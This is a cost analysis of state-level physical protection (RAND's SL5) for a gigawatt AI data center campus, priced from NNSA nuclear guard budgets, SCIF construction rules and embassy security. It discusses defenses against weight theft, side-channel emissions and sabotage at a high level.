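# What state-level physical protection would cost at a gigawatt AI campus, priced from nuclear guard forces, classified buildings and embassies

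## What state-level physical protection means and why its price is disputed

An AI campus is a group of data centers, with their own power supply and cooling, where a company trains and runs large AI models. A campus whose servers draw 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip. State-level physical protection means guards, walls, shielding, sensors and vetted builders good enough to withstand a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Securing a campus also requires protecting its software, networks and chips.

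The US government has bought this kind of protection for decades for nuclear weapons sites, rooms where officials handle classified intelligence, and embassies in hostile capitals, and it publishes much of what it spends. There are few published figures for AI campuses. They range from under 1 percent of the cost of the computers to "tens of billions", and they mostly measure different things.

### What a state might steal or sabotage

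The most compact target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that encode what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that they matter more than most other files because a thief who has them doesn't need the computing power, data and know-how that went into building the model, and needs little beyond enough computers to run it. Their size helps the defender somewhat, because they fill terabytes and nobody can memorize them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that they are also harder to move out unnoticed than a document.

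Other assets are smaller and leak more easily. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better. These are spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) adds training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a half-trained model that operators save to resume training after a failure. A stolen checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and a corrupted one can ruin or poison a long training run.

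An attacker near the machines has options that a remote hacker lacks. Shah and Feldman (2026) note that an attacker can walk into a data center shared by several tenants and plant a spying device or alter the hardware. IAPS describes attackers who measure equipment's electromagnetic or power emissions to work out encryption keys, and others who tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. A state may also only want to disable the site. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in March 2026, an attack that Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) discusses.

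In the United States, it is unclear who is responsible for responding to such an attack. Data centers are not designated as critical infrastructure, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), so no federal agency is assigned to lead a national response. A cost estimate therefore cannot assume that the government will provide the defense for free.

### RAND's five security levels

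RAND, a nonprofit research organization, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and gave each class a matching level of security:

- Security Level 1 (SL1) can likely thwart amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- SL2 can likely thwart most opportunistic attempts by professionals who spend moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 can likely thwart criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
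- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, which the top states can mount more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 is a system for which one could plausibly claim that it thwarts most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, the handful that a leading state puts first.

The wording is weaker at the highest level, where "likely" is replaced by a plausible claim. Each level adds physical measures. SL2 includes guards and a visitor log, and SL3 adds sweeps for intruders and hidden devices. SL4 adds more guards, a ban on devices near the weights, and protection from the simplest attacks that exploit stray emissions. SL5 adds significantly more guarding, supervised access for everyone, and protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most closely held intelligence. RAND gave no staffing numbers for any of these measures.

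The RAND report's scope was also narrower than the phrase "state-level" suggests. Its 38 attack routes include armed break-in and military takeover, but only as ways to steal weights. It doesn't cover sabotage, so a budget for SL5 as RAND originally defined it could be complete without drone defense.

Thiergart's conference talk *Security* (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were at around SL2 to SL3. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators can now build SL5 facilities with proven technology, if the facilities only run finished models. These facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and tight limits on who may enter, which rules out most commercial uses. Training is harder to secure because researchers keep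 changing the code and need to see the results.

RAND's 32 interviewees did not agree on what the top security levels require, so they would not agree on the price either. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also differed widely on how feasible physical break-ins are, and disagreed most about measures that would slow down the work.

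### What the SL5 Standard asks of buildings

The most specific public list of requirements comes from the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. According to the group's page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI organizations does not reach SL5. The group's preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), concentrates on things that take years to arrange, including buildings. The adversary in the draft is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

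For buildings, the draft borrows from the rules for classified rooms. A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room or building that the government has accredited for highly classified intelligence. The intelligence directive ICD 705 and its technical specifications set the rules for building and accrediting SCIFs. Thiergart and colleagues apply a subset of these rules to "Red Zones", the areas that hold any system with network access to protected models or secrets.

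A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that blocks enough sound to prevent eavesdropping. The draft prohibits windows except where safety codes require them, and those windows must not open and must be shielded against radio and optical leaks. Every duct, pipe and power line that crosses the barrier must leave its protection intact. This is a nuisance in an office, but it affects most of the engineering in a hall that takes in many megawatts of electricity and sends the heat back out through water or air.

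TEMPEST is the name for measures against eavesdropping on the signals that electronic equipment unintentionally gives off. The draft calls for radio shielding around the Red Zone, dedicated power conditioning so that nobody can read activity from the power line, and wired equipment only. Servers that handle the protected weights also go into shielded racks built to a National Security Agency specification. The Foundation for American Innovation found that ordinary data center standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified settings.

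Sensors must cover every entry point on the perimeter, with motion detection inside. When an alarm sounds, responders have 5 minutes to arrive if secret material is left in the open, and 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers whenever the room is empty. A server hall that runs day and night is much closer to the first case, and on a site of hundreds of acres, a 5-minute limit largely determines how many guards are needed and where they wait. Entrances have interlocking double doors that admit one person at a time. Inside, two authorized people must be present at all times, and everyone without the highest clearance needs a continuous escort. Outside the enclosure, the draft calls for further layers, such as fences, access control for the building and controlled areas around the Red Zone, so that guards notice an intruder before the intruder reaches the last wall.

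The cost depends most on how much of the campus needs this protection, which the draft only partly settles. Training and inference both need direct access to the weights, so the servers that do either belong in the innermost zone. On a campus built to train and run one company's best models, that could mean nearly the whole server floor. A company that keeps its most sensitive model in a single building would need a far smaller zone. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether the innermost zone needs its own rack, room or building, how strong the rack shielding must be, and which class of TEMPEST protection applies. They also ask whether self-certification of a building, which the draft allows, gives the same assurance as accreditation by government inspectors. The subset of ICD 705 that applies depends on whether the operator fears only theft of weights and keys, or sabotage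 too.

### Three things the government already pays for

The physical sections of the draft include no prices, so an estimate has to use prices from places that already face similar threats. Nuclear sites, classified buildings and embassies all have long public spending records, and each fits a different part of the problem.

A protective force is the armed, uniformed guard force of a US Energy Department nuclear site. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the department's weapons sites, asks Congress to fund these forces every year, so their budgets can be used to estimate the annual cost of guards. The comparison with AI data centers has some basis. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* quotes former officials and industry insiders who would bring data center security closer to that of nuclear power plants. RAND's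 *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) ranked Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear warheads, among the most promising of 22 locations for large AI data centers. The comparison is imperfect because a protective force guards material that a thief must physically carry off, whereas AI model weights can also be stolen over a network.

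SCIF construction costs can be used to estimate the cost of the enclosure, meaning the one-off extra cost of walls, doors, shielding and alarms over an ordinary building, usually given per square foot. Most SCIFs are offices and meeting rooms, though, so their prices are unlikely to apply unchanged to a server hall.

The third record comes from secure embassies, which the State Department builds in foreign countries while the host government may be trying to bug them. Their budgets can show what construction security costs, including vetting the workers, watching the site, and controlling materials from the factory to installation. This too is a one-off cost. An American campus has the advantage of being on home soil, but it is far larger than any embassy and has to be built much faster.

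### What others have said about the total

The best-known figure comes from Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report. In a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Nevo proposed that the government and industry jointly build full-scale SL5 facilities, which would need "tens of billions in funding". That figure covers the construction of multiple whole facilities, in coordination with chip manufacturers and cloud providers, and Nevo doesn't split it between the data centers and their protection. Since an ordinary gigawatt campus already costs tens of billions, the figure is compatible with a security premium (the cost of protection above what a commercial operator would spend on security anyway) of either 1 percent or 50 percent. The essay also asks for a feasibility study and small pilot sites first, so the figure is probably best read as an order of magnitude for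 a building program.

RAND's summary of its 2026 work on inference sites gives no cost and recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

Industry figures are lower and use a different base, construction cost. The Security Industry Association (2025) puts security budgets for commercial data centers near 5 percent of total build cost, compared with an older rule of thumb of 1 to 1.5 percent. *The Next AI Arms Race Is About Fortifying DataCenters*, a page by the consultancy Guidepost Solutions, quotes the firm's own John Bekisz as saying that advanced security costs "as much as five percent of construction costs". Neither figure is for protection against a top-priority state operation. Construction cost may also exclude the chips, which are a large part of an AI campus's cost. If buildings, power and cooling made up a third of the total, 5 percent of construction cost would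 be under 2 percent of the campus's total cost.

The lowest figure is for shielding alone. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that the parts for metal enclosures, jammers and sensors around groups of eight racks would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computing cluster. The design is meant to let inspectors check that a data center's owner is keeping to a treaty. It assumes the building is already guarded, and the estimate excludes labor. The design also accepts a leak of a few kilobits per second, because a fairly small model of 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak out at 5 kilobits per second. That is a strong argument for weights, but a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a fraction of a second at the same rate, and the SL5 draft is meant to protect keys as well. MIRI's figure is therefore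 weak evidence about the cost of SL5, though it is good evidence that sheet metal and antennas need not be expensive.

All of these numbers depend on when the security is built. IAPS, drawing on input from 21 experts, found that building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and some features may be impossible to retrofit.

### A test for marginal and major

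In this report, whether state-level physical protection is expensive depends on the security premium as a share of the campus's cost, including chips. Below about 5 percent, the protection counts as a marginal cost. Above about 20 percent, it counts as a major one, and in between it is arguable. These thresholds were chosen for this report and do not come from any agency or standard.

The 5 and 20 percent thresholds have some basis. Industry sources put the high end of commercial security spending at about 5 percent, and an owner could absorb an ordinary construction overrun of that size without cancelling the project. At 20 percent, five protected campuses cost as much as six unprotected ones, which is enough to change a company's building plans. For every $10 billion of campus cost, 5 percent is $500 million and 20 percent is $2 billion.

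A one-off security premium should be measured as a share of the campus's capital cost, and a yearly guard bill as a share of its annual cost. Comparing one year of guard costs with the whole construction budget would make almost any force look cheap.

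## Setting the reference campus and its cost

A security premium of $1 billion is 2.6 percent of the cost of a typical gigawatt campus if that cost includes the chips, and 8.3 percent if it covers only land, buildings, power and cooling. This report therefore calculates percentages for one reference campus at a fixed price. It is in the United States, and its servers draw 1 gigawatt.

### What a gigawatt costs to build

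Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates the cost of the largest data centers. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which runs to December 2026, lowers that figure to $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works.

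Epoch estimates these costs without access to the owners' accounts. It measures the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, uses that to estimate how much power the servers can draw, and checks the result against permits and company statements. It then multiplies the power by a fixed cost per watt, which is the same for every type of chip because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. Actual costs vary with the negotiated price of the hardware, local wages and tax breaks.

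The campus costs less per gigawatt of total power than per gigawatt of server power, because total power also includes electricity for cooling and power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total power to server power. Epoch AI assumes a peak-load PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and 1.4 for other operators. Dividing $38 billion by these ratios gives $32 billion and $27 billion per gigawatt of total power, so confusing the two measures produces an error of 20 to 40 percent. Epoch quotes a typical figure of $30 billion.

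*Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), by the Columbia Business School economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, gives a higher estimate of about $41 billion per gigawatt of total power. It is based on a 200-megawatt campus with a $2.2 billion facility, $0.4 billion of power works and $5.6 billion of computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, only 167 megawatts are available for servers, so the cost per gigawatt of server power is $49 billion.

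The brokerage Bernstein compared chips in October 2026. 财联社's *海外研选* (2026), a Chinese news agency's account of the research, puts the cost at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt of total power. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems are at the top of the range, about 8 percent above its older GB200 systems at $36.5 billion. The range is narrow because cheaper systems also tend to draw less power. One of Google's systems costs less than 40 percent as much as a Rubin rack, but a gigawatt site holds 9,783 of them or 3,557 Rubin racks, so the hardware totals differ by only $0.5 billion.

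A third estimate is for an actual location, Abilene, Texas, where Bloomberg Intelligence put the cost of a 1-gigawatt data center at $30.7 billion, according to IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026). The ten components in that article add up to only $29.1 billion, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

| Estimate | Published cost per gigawatt | Power counted | Cost per gigawatt of server power |
|---|---|---|---|
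| Epoch AI, 2025 | $44 billion | Servers | $44 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $38 billion | Servers | $38 billion |
| Bernstein, GB200, in 财联社 | $36.5 billion | Total | $42 billion |
| Bernstein, Rubin, in 财联社 | $39.5 billion | Total | $45 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $41 billion | Total | $49 billion |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in IT之家 | $30.7 billion | Unclear | $31 billion to $43 billion |

The conversions use a PUE of 1.15 for Bernstein, the brokerage's own assumption, and 1.2 for Van Nieuwerburgh. The upper end for Bloomberg Intelligence assumes total power and a PUE of 1.4.

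Companies that sell the hardware give higher figures. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Nvidia estimated $50 billion to $60 billion in 2025, and Bernstein thought Nvidia was anticipating more expensive chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost at $60 billion to $80 billion in The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*. The manufacturer Foxconn's figure of $47 billion, in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, assumes 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. This figure adds little new information because Bernstein used the same rack price until October, when it lowered its assumption to $7.52 million, mostly because of memory.

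The reference campus costs $38 billion in 2026 dollars, which is Epoch's current estimate. This is at the low end of the estimates, so any security premium is a larger percentage of it. If protection adds only a small percentage here, it would add an even smaller one on the higher estimates. With Van Nieuwerburgh's $49 billion, every percentage would be about a fifth lower.

The $12 billion estimate for construction is uncertain. The consultancy CRA (2025) also gives about $12 million per megawatt for a hyperscale data center, but Bernstein's and Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for everything except computing equipment come to about $15 billion and $16 billion when converted to server power. Building costs are also rising. Quartz (2026) describes a Michigan campus whose price more than doubled from a first estimate of $7 billion.

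### What a gigawatt costs per year

Guards are an annual expense, so we compare their cost with the campus's annual cost. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that a campus with 1 gigawatt of server power costs the hyperscaler that owns and runs it about $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. This covers energy, maintenance, staff, water and taxes, as well as capital costs spread over the life of the assets. The estimate is based on GB200 systems, grid power and average US prices.

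Epoch spreads the capital costs with a capital recovery factor, the fraction by which a one-off cost is multiplied to turn it into an equal yearly charge. For a discount rate r and a life of n years, the formula is:

CRF = r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

Multiplying the cost by the factor gives the yearly payment that would repay a loan for the whole cost, with interest at rate r, by the end of year n. The factor is higher than 1/n because the payments also cover interest. At a 10 percent discount rate, for example, an asset that lasts 15 years has a factor of 0.131, almost twice 1/15 (0.067).

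Epoch uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for facilities. The factor is higher for servers because they need replacing sooner. Epoch's discount rate is the average cost of capital in the computer services industry.

With the facilities factor, $1 billion of walls costs $130 million per year. The same spending on equipment that wears out as fast as servers would cost $240 million per year. This report uses 0.13 for fences, walls and shielded rooms, but cameras, radars and other electronics may need a factor closer to 0.24. At a 10 percent discount rate, even a wall that lasted forever would cost $100 million per year for each $1 billion spent, so a very long life lowers the annual cost only slightly.

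Epoch's two models roughly agree. Applying the factors to $26 billion of computing equipment and $12 billion of construction gives $7.8 billion a year. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion at Epoch's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71 percent of capacity and a PUE of 1.14. That leaves only about $0.1 billion for everything else, which seems too little to cover maintenance and property tax. The two models therefore probably don't use exactly the same capital costs.

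The life of the chips affects the annual cost far more than any of these smaller items. Epoch's total rises to about $13 billion per year if computing equipment lasts three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A guard force costing $400 million per year would be 3.1 percent of the first total and 5.7 percent of the second.

### How large a gigawatt campus is

Security costs also depend on the length of the fence, the floor area inside it and the number of people who work there. The figures below give a sense of the range at four large American campuses. They come from company announcements and press reports in 2024 and 2025 and describe plans, some of which have since grown.

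| Campus | Total power | Land | Buildings | Floor area | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas (OpenAI and Oracle) | 1.2 GW | – | 8 | 4 million sq ft | – |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 2 GW | 2,250 acres | – | 4 million sq ft | 500 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 2.2 GW | 1,200 acres | About 30 | – | 1,000 |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | – | 315 acres | 3 | 1.2 million sq ft | 500 |

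Abilene is the closest match to the reference campus. After comparing six sources, Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts of total power per building. Eight buildings would therefore draw 1.18 gigawatts, of which between 0.84 and 0.98 gigawatts would reach the servers, depending on the power usage effectiveness (PUE). The last two buildings were due to start operating in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

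The reference campus therefore has eight buildings totaling 4 million square feet of floor area. The plans for Hyperion fit much more power into the same area, so a denser design could need perhaps half as much space. The number of racks also depends on how much power each one draws. At the 142 kilowatts per rack that Van Nieuwerburgh uses for Nvidia's GB300 systems, 1 gigawatt of servers fills about 7,000 racks. With Rubin racks at 220 kilowatts, and a tenth of the power set aside for other computing equipment as Bernstein assumes, the number falls to about 4,100. The reference campus has 7,000 racks, which gives the higher cost for any protection priced by the rack.

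Land use ranges from about 550 acres per gigawatt of total power at New Carlisle to about 1,100 at Hyperion. The reference campus has 1,000 acres. A square site of that size would be 1.25 miles on each side and need 5 miles of fence. Real sites are less regular and need more fence for the same area. Some are also split up. Epoch AI counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center if they are usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and a campus that spread out would need several fences.

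Extra land is cheap by comparison. Bloomberg Intelligence's Abilene budget includes $180 million for land, 0.6 percent of the total. An owner could double the site to keep strangers farther from the buildings with little effect on the budget, although the longer fence would need more sensors and patrols.

Staff numbers are the least reliable of these figures. Bernstein's 2025 analysis put staffing at 8 to 10 people for a 20-gigawatt complex, while companies announce hundreds of jobs for much smaller sites. Companies have an incentive to announce high numbers because local governments often grant tax breaks in return for jobs. The reference campus has 500 permanent staff, not counting the extra guards that state-level protection would require. The construction workforce is several times larger.

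### What operators already spend on security

Ordinary commercial security is the baseline to subtract from any estimate. The industry's figure of 5 percent comes from Dunton (2025), *Securing Data Centers*, a white paper from the Security Industry Association, which is a trade body for companies that make, sell and install security equipment. Amy Dunton is managing partner of a security firm and co-chairs the association's subcommittee on perimeter security. The paper argues that operators spend too little, but it cites no survey of their budgets, so the 5 percent is probably best treated as a practitioner's rule of thumb.

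The paper is also less definite about the number than later quotations suggest. Dunton says that physical protection gets "5% or less" of build budgets at many data centers, and sometimes under 1 percent when major companies build at scale. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a gigawatt campus. Under the Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, operators should base security spending on formal risk assessments, and neither percentage is a target they have to meet.

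"Build cost" almost certainly excludes chips. Dunton's sample budget consists of land, the building shell, electrical systems, cooling, fire suppression and fit-out, which together make up 98.7 percent, and physical security, which makes up the other 1.3 percent. Computing equipment is about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and none of these items could include it.

At 5 percent of the $12 billion construction cost, baseline security spending on the reference campus is $600 million, or 1.6 percent of the campus's full $38 billion cost. At 1 percent of construction, it is $120 million, or 0.3 percent of the full cost. Applying the 5 percent to the full cost by mistake would give a baseline of $1.9 billion, which is more than three times too high. A security program that cost $1.9 billion would then appear to add nothing to what operators already spend.

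This kind of mistake is easy to make with real budgets, because it isn't always clear whether they include chips. In an earlier draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put the total investment in Hyperion at around $30 billion for about 2 gigawatts. That is $15 billion per gigawatt, close to the cost of construction alone, so the figure probably leaves out most of the computing equipment.

The reference campus has a commercial baseline of $120 million, with a high case of $600 million. Using the lower figure makes the security premium larger, so the choice is cautious in the same way as the $38 billion total. Both baseline figures are one-off costs from building budgets. They exclude commercial guards' wages, which would have to be deducted separately from any yearly guard bill.

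### The reference values

| Item | Value | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Server power | 1 GW | – |
| Capital cost | $38 billion | One-off |
| Computing equipment | $26 billion | One-off, part of capital cost |
| Construction, land and utilities | $12 billion | One-off, part of capital cost |
| Annual cost | $8.5 billion | Yearly |
| Land | 1,000 acres, with a 5-mile fence | – |
| Buildings | 8, with 4 million sq ft in total | – |
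| Racks | 7,000 | – |
| Permanent staff | 500 | – |
| Commercial security baseline | $120 million (high case $600 million) | One-off |

All costs are in approximate 2026 dollars. The 5 percent threshold is $1.9 billion for one-off costs and $425 million for yearly costs. The 20 percent threshold is $7.6 billion for one-off costs and $1.7 billion for yearly costs. The $1.9 billion threshold is within ordinary budgeting for a project this size, since Bloomberg Intelligence's budget for Abilene includes $2.79 billion for contingencies.

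A building measure can reach the 5 percent threshold for capital cost without reaching the one for annual cost. Walls that cost $1.9 billion are exactly 5 percent of the capital cost, but their yearly charge of $247 million is only 2.9 percent of the annual cost, because walls last much longer than the chips that make up most of a campus's cost. The walls would have to cost about $3.3 billion to reach 5 percent of the annual cost.

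## Pricing the guard force from Energy Department budgets

A guard force about the size of the one at Y-12, the Tennessee plant that stores weapons-grade uranium, would cost the reference campus roughly $150 million a year for the officers alone. That is 1.8 percent of the campus's annual cost, well under the 5 percent threshold. Neither RAND nor the SL5 draft gives a number of guards, so this figure combines NNSA's cost per officer with an estimate of how many officers the campus would need.

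### NNSA's security budget

NNSA runs its guards, sensors and clearances through a program called Defense Nuclear Security, which covers more than 6,000 buildings and 60,000 people. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* breaks the program's budget into six running costs and one construction project, shown here in millions of dollars:

| Budget line | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
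|---|---|---|---|
| Protective forces | 544.7 | 666.0 | 689.1 |
| Physical security systems | 190.1 | 235.4 | 251.4 |
| Information security | 72.1 | 80.0 | 62.3 |
| Personnel security | 63.6 | 76.8 | 83.0 |
| Nuclear material control and accountability | 53.4 | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| Security program operations and planning | 106.2 | 123.4 | 155.0 |
| Construction at Y-12 | 54.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,084.1** | **1,245.4** | **1,305.8** |

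Protective forces account for 53 percent of the 2027 request. That line pays for the officers and their training, weapons, ammunition, vehicles and performance tests. Physical security systems are the fences, sensors and drone defenses, and personnel security is mostly clearances and badges. Information security includes the handling of classified documents and searches for hidden listening devices. The planning line covers site security plans, risk assessments, incident reports and checks on whether foreigners own or control a contractor.

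Fiscal 2027 runs from October 2026 to September 2027, so its prices fit the reference campus without adjustment. Congress may not grant the full request. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* reports that a House committee's bill would give NNSA as a whole 17 percent less than it requested. The possible shortfall matters little for unit costs, because the enacted 2026 guard budget is only 3 percent below the 2027 request.

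Much of the increase in NNSA's security spending from 2025 to 2026 probably comes from taking over costs that the Department of Energy's environmental cleanup program used to pay. According to the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026), NNSA's security spending at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina rose from $9.9 million to $131.1 million, while the cleanup program's security spending there fell from $170.0 million to $70.6 million. Excluding Savannah River, NNSA's running costs for security grew by about 9 percent.

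The table also leaves out the share of security costs paid by other agencies and outside customers who use the sites. The Department of Energy estimates that share at $52.6 million in 2027, half of it at Sandia National Laboratories, so actual spending is about 4 percent higher than the request.

### Cost per officer

NNSA employs more than 2,200 protective force officers. Dividing $689.1 million by 2,200 gives about $313,000 per officer per year. Dividing the whole security budget by the same number gives $594,000, which is useful only as a ceiling because it includes the cost of sensors, clearances and employees who do other jobs.

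Even $313,000 per officer may be too high. If "more than 2,200" means 2,290 officers, the figure falls to $301,000. If the department counted its officers before NNSA took over the Savannah River bill, the 2025 guard budget is the better match and implies only $248,000.

The department's other security forces provide a check:

| Force | Yearly cost | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA protective forces | $689.1 million | 2,200 officers | $313,000 |
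| NNSA convoy agents, pilots and staff | $144.0 million | 506 employees | $285,000 |
| Idaho National Laboratory, all security | $170 million | 500 employees | $340,000 |
| Science laboratories, all physical security | $113.4 million | 550 employees | $206,000 |

The convoy agents are federal employees who escort nuclear weapons on the road. Salaries and benefits come to $216,000 per employee, and the rest of their budget pays for travel, medical checks, training and support. A separate budget covers their trucks and aircraft.

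The Idaho figures come from Idaho National Laboratory's job advertisement for a *Director of Safeguards and Security*, which describes a budget of more than $170 million and a staff of more than 500, including a protective force. Because both numbers are minimums, the cost per person is approximate. It also includes equipment and office staff, so it should be higher than the cost of an officer alone.

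The lowest figure, $206,000, is for the department's 10 science laboratories and three related federal sites. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security* puts labor at about 90 percent of their physical security needs. Most of these laboratories do not hold material that could be made into a bomb, although armed officers with advanced tactical training protect one building at Oak Ridge. The difference between $206,000 and about $300,000 is probably a fair measure of the added cost of training and equipping a force for a gunfight rather than for checking badges and answering alarms.

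### Why the average site misleads

NNSA's 2027 request includes $1,122.9 million for its eight main sites, an average of $140 million each. Another $182.9 million is for headquarters in Washington and an administrative complex in Albuquerque. Including that money raises the average to $163 million per site.

The Department of Energy also publishes a security budget for each site, and the largest is more than four times the smallest. The table adds Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to a different part of the department, and compares each budget with the reference campus's annual cost of $8.5 billion.

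| Site | Main work | 2027 security request | Share of campus annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | Tritium and plutonium | $228.3 million | 2.7% |
| Y-12 | Enriched uranium | $227.6 million | 2.7% |
| Pantex | Warhead assembly | $180.0 million | 2.1% |
| Los Alamos | Weapon design and plutonium | $160.7 million | 1.9% |
| Idaho | Reactor research | $160.0 million | 1.9% |
| Nevada | Underground experiments | $147.8 million | 1.7% |
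| Livermore | Weapon design | $103.0 million | 1.2% |
| Sandia | Weapon engineering | $98.1 million | 1.2% |
| Kansas City | Non-nuclear parts | $52.2 million | 0.6% |

Savannah River's figure combines $153.5 million from NNSA with $74.8 million from the cleanup program. The total puts it level with Y-12 at the top of NNSA's sites, though it would rank fourth on NNSA funding alone. Idaho's figure, from the nuclear energy volume of the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, includes $1.4 million for the local operations office and has not changed since 2025.

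Much of the difference in cost between sites comes from what they hold. Kansas City, which makes mechanical and electronic parts, costs less than a quarter as much to protect as Y-12. The department spends even less at sites that no longer do sensitive work, such as two closed uranium enrichment plants. Its 2027 security request is $18.4 million for the plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and $19.2 million for the one in Portsmouth, Ohio.

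Y-12 is probably the closest match for the reference campus. It is a compact industrial plant of roughly 800 acres, compared with the campus's 1,000, and its most valuable material is concentrated in a few buildings. The Nevada site is larger than Rhode Island, so its budget is little help in estimating the cost of guarding a square mile and a half.

Officers at the department's science laboratories already guard data centers used for the Genesis Mission, the government's program to build a shared AI platform for research. Physical security at the laboratories' 13 sites averages $8.7 million per site, about a sixteenth of the NNSA average, and guards account for $4.6 million of that. This spending is evidence of what the government thinks a research data center needs, but it is weak evidence about SL5 because the laboratories host many visiting scientists and much of their work is unclassified.

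### How many officers a post requires

Site budgets give a total but don't show what it buys, and the obvious ways of scaling them to a data center don't work. According to the Department of Energy, NNSA's contractors employ about 60,000 workers, or 27 for each officer. The reference campus has 500 permanent staff, so the same ratio would give it 18 officers, while scaling by the number of buildings would give it three.

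Counting posts works better. A post is a position that someone must fill at all times, such as a gate or a seat in a response vehicle. A year has 8,760 hours, so if each officer spends 1,800 hours a year on post, one post needs 8,760 / 1,800 = 4.9 officers. Security planners call this number the relief factor. At $313,000 per officer, a post costs $1.5 million per year, or $174 per hour.

The 1,800 hours are an assumption, reached by subtracting seven weeks for leave, illness and training from the 2,080 paid hours in a year of 40-hour weeks. Combat-trained officers may well train more than this allows. At 1,600 hours per officer, a post needs 5.5 officers and costs $1.7 million. At 2,000 hours, which would probably require regular overtime, it needs 4.4 officers and costs $1.4 million. The cost per post is therefore uncertain by about 10 percent in either direction, but the number of posts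 a campus needs is much more uncertain.

### Fifty or a hundred posts

The illustration below gives the reference campus either a lean force of 50 posts or a heavy force of 100. The number of officers on each duty is a judgment informed by the SL5 draft's rules on controlled entrances, layered defenses and response times.

| Duty | Lean force | Heavy force |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicle gates | 6 | 6 |
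| Entrances to eight buildings | 16 | 32 |
| Patrols inside buildings | 8 | 16 |
| Perimeter patrols | 4 | 8 |
| Main and backup alarm stations | 4 | 4 |
| Armed response teams | 10 | 32 |
| Shift supervisors | 2 | 2 |
| **Total posts** | **50** | **100** |
| **Officers employed** | **243** | **487** |
| **Yearly cost** | **$76 million** | **$152 million** |
| **Share of campus annual cost** | **0.9%** | **1.8%** |

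One central team could reach any building on this campus within the draft's 5-minute response limit, provided that it leaves at once and doesn't lose minutes at a locked door. The site is 1.25 miles on each side, so a vehicle averaging 25 miles per hour needs about 2 minutes to drive from the center to a corner and about 4 minutes to cross from corner to corner. A second team covers the possibility that the first alarm is a diversion. On a campus with buildings several miles apart, each cluster would need its own response team.

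These forces are similar in size to real ones. With a relief factor of 4.9, NNSA's 2,200 officers can fill about 450 posts, an average of 57 per site, which is slightly more than the lean force. If officers are distributed in proportion to security spending, Y-12 has around 450 and can fill about 90 posts, slightly fewer than the heavy force. Some of those officers are trainers or managers, so the real number of posts is probably lower.

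The shares are small because the campus is so expensive to run. Guard costs would reach the 5 percent threshold of $425 million only with 279 round-the-clock posts, or nearly 1,360 officers, which is more than 60 percent of NNSA's whole force. NNSA's entire security budget, across all sites and budget lines, would equal 15 percent of the campus's annual cost, still below the 20 percent threshold.

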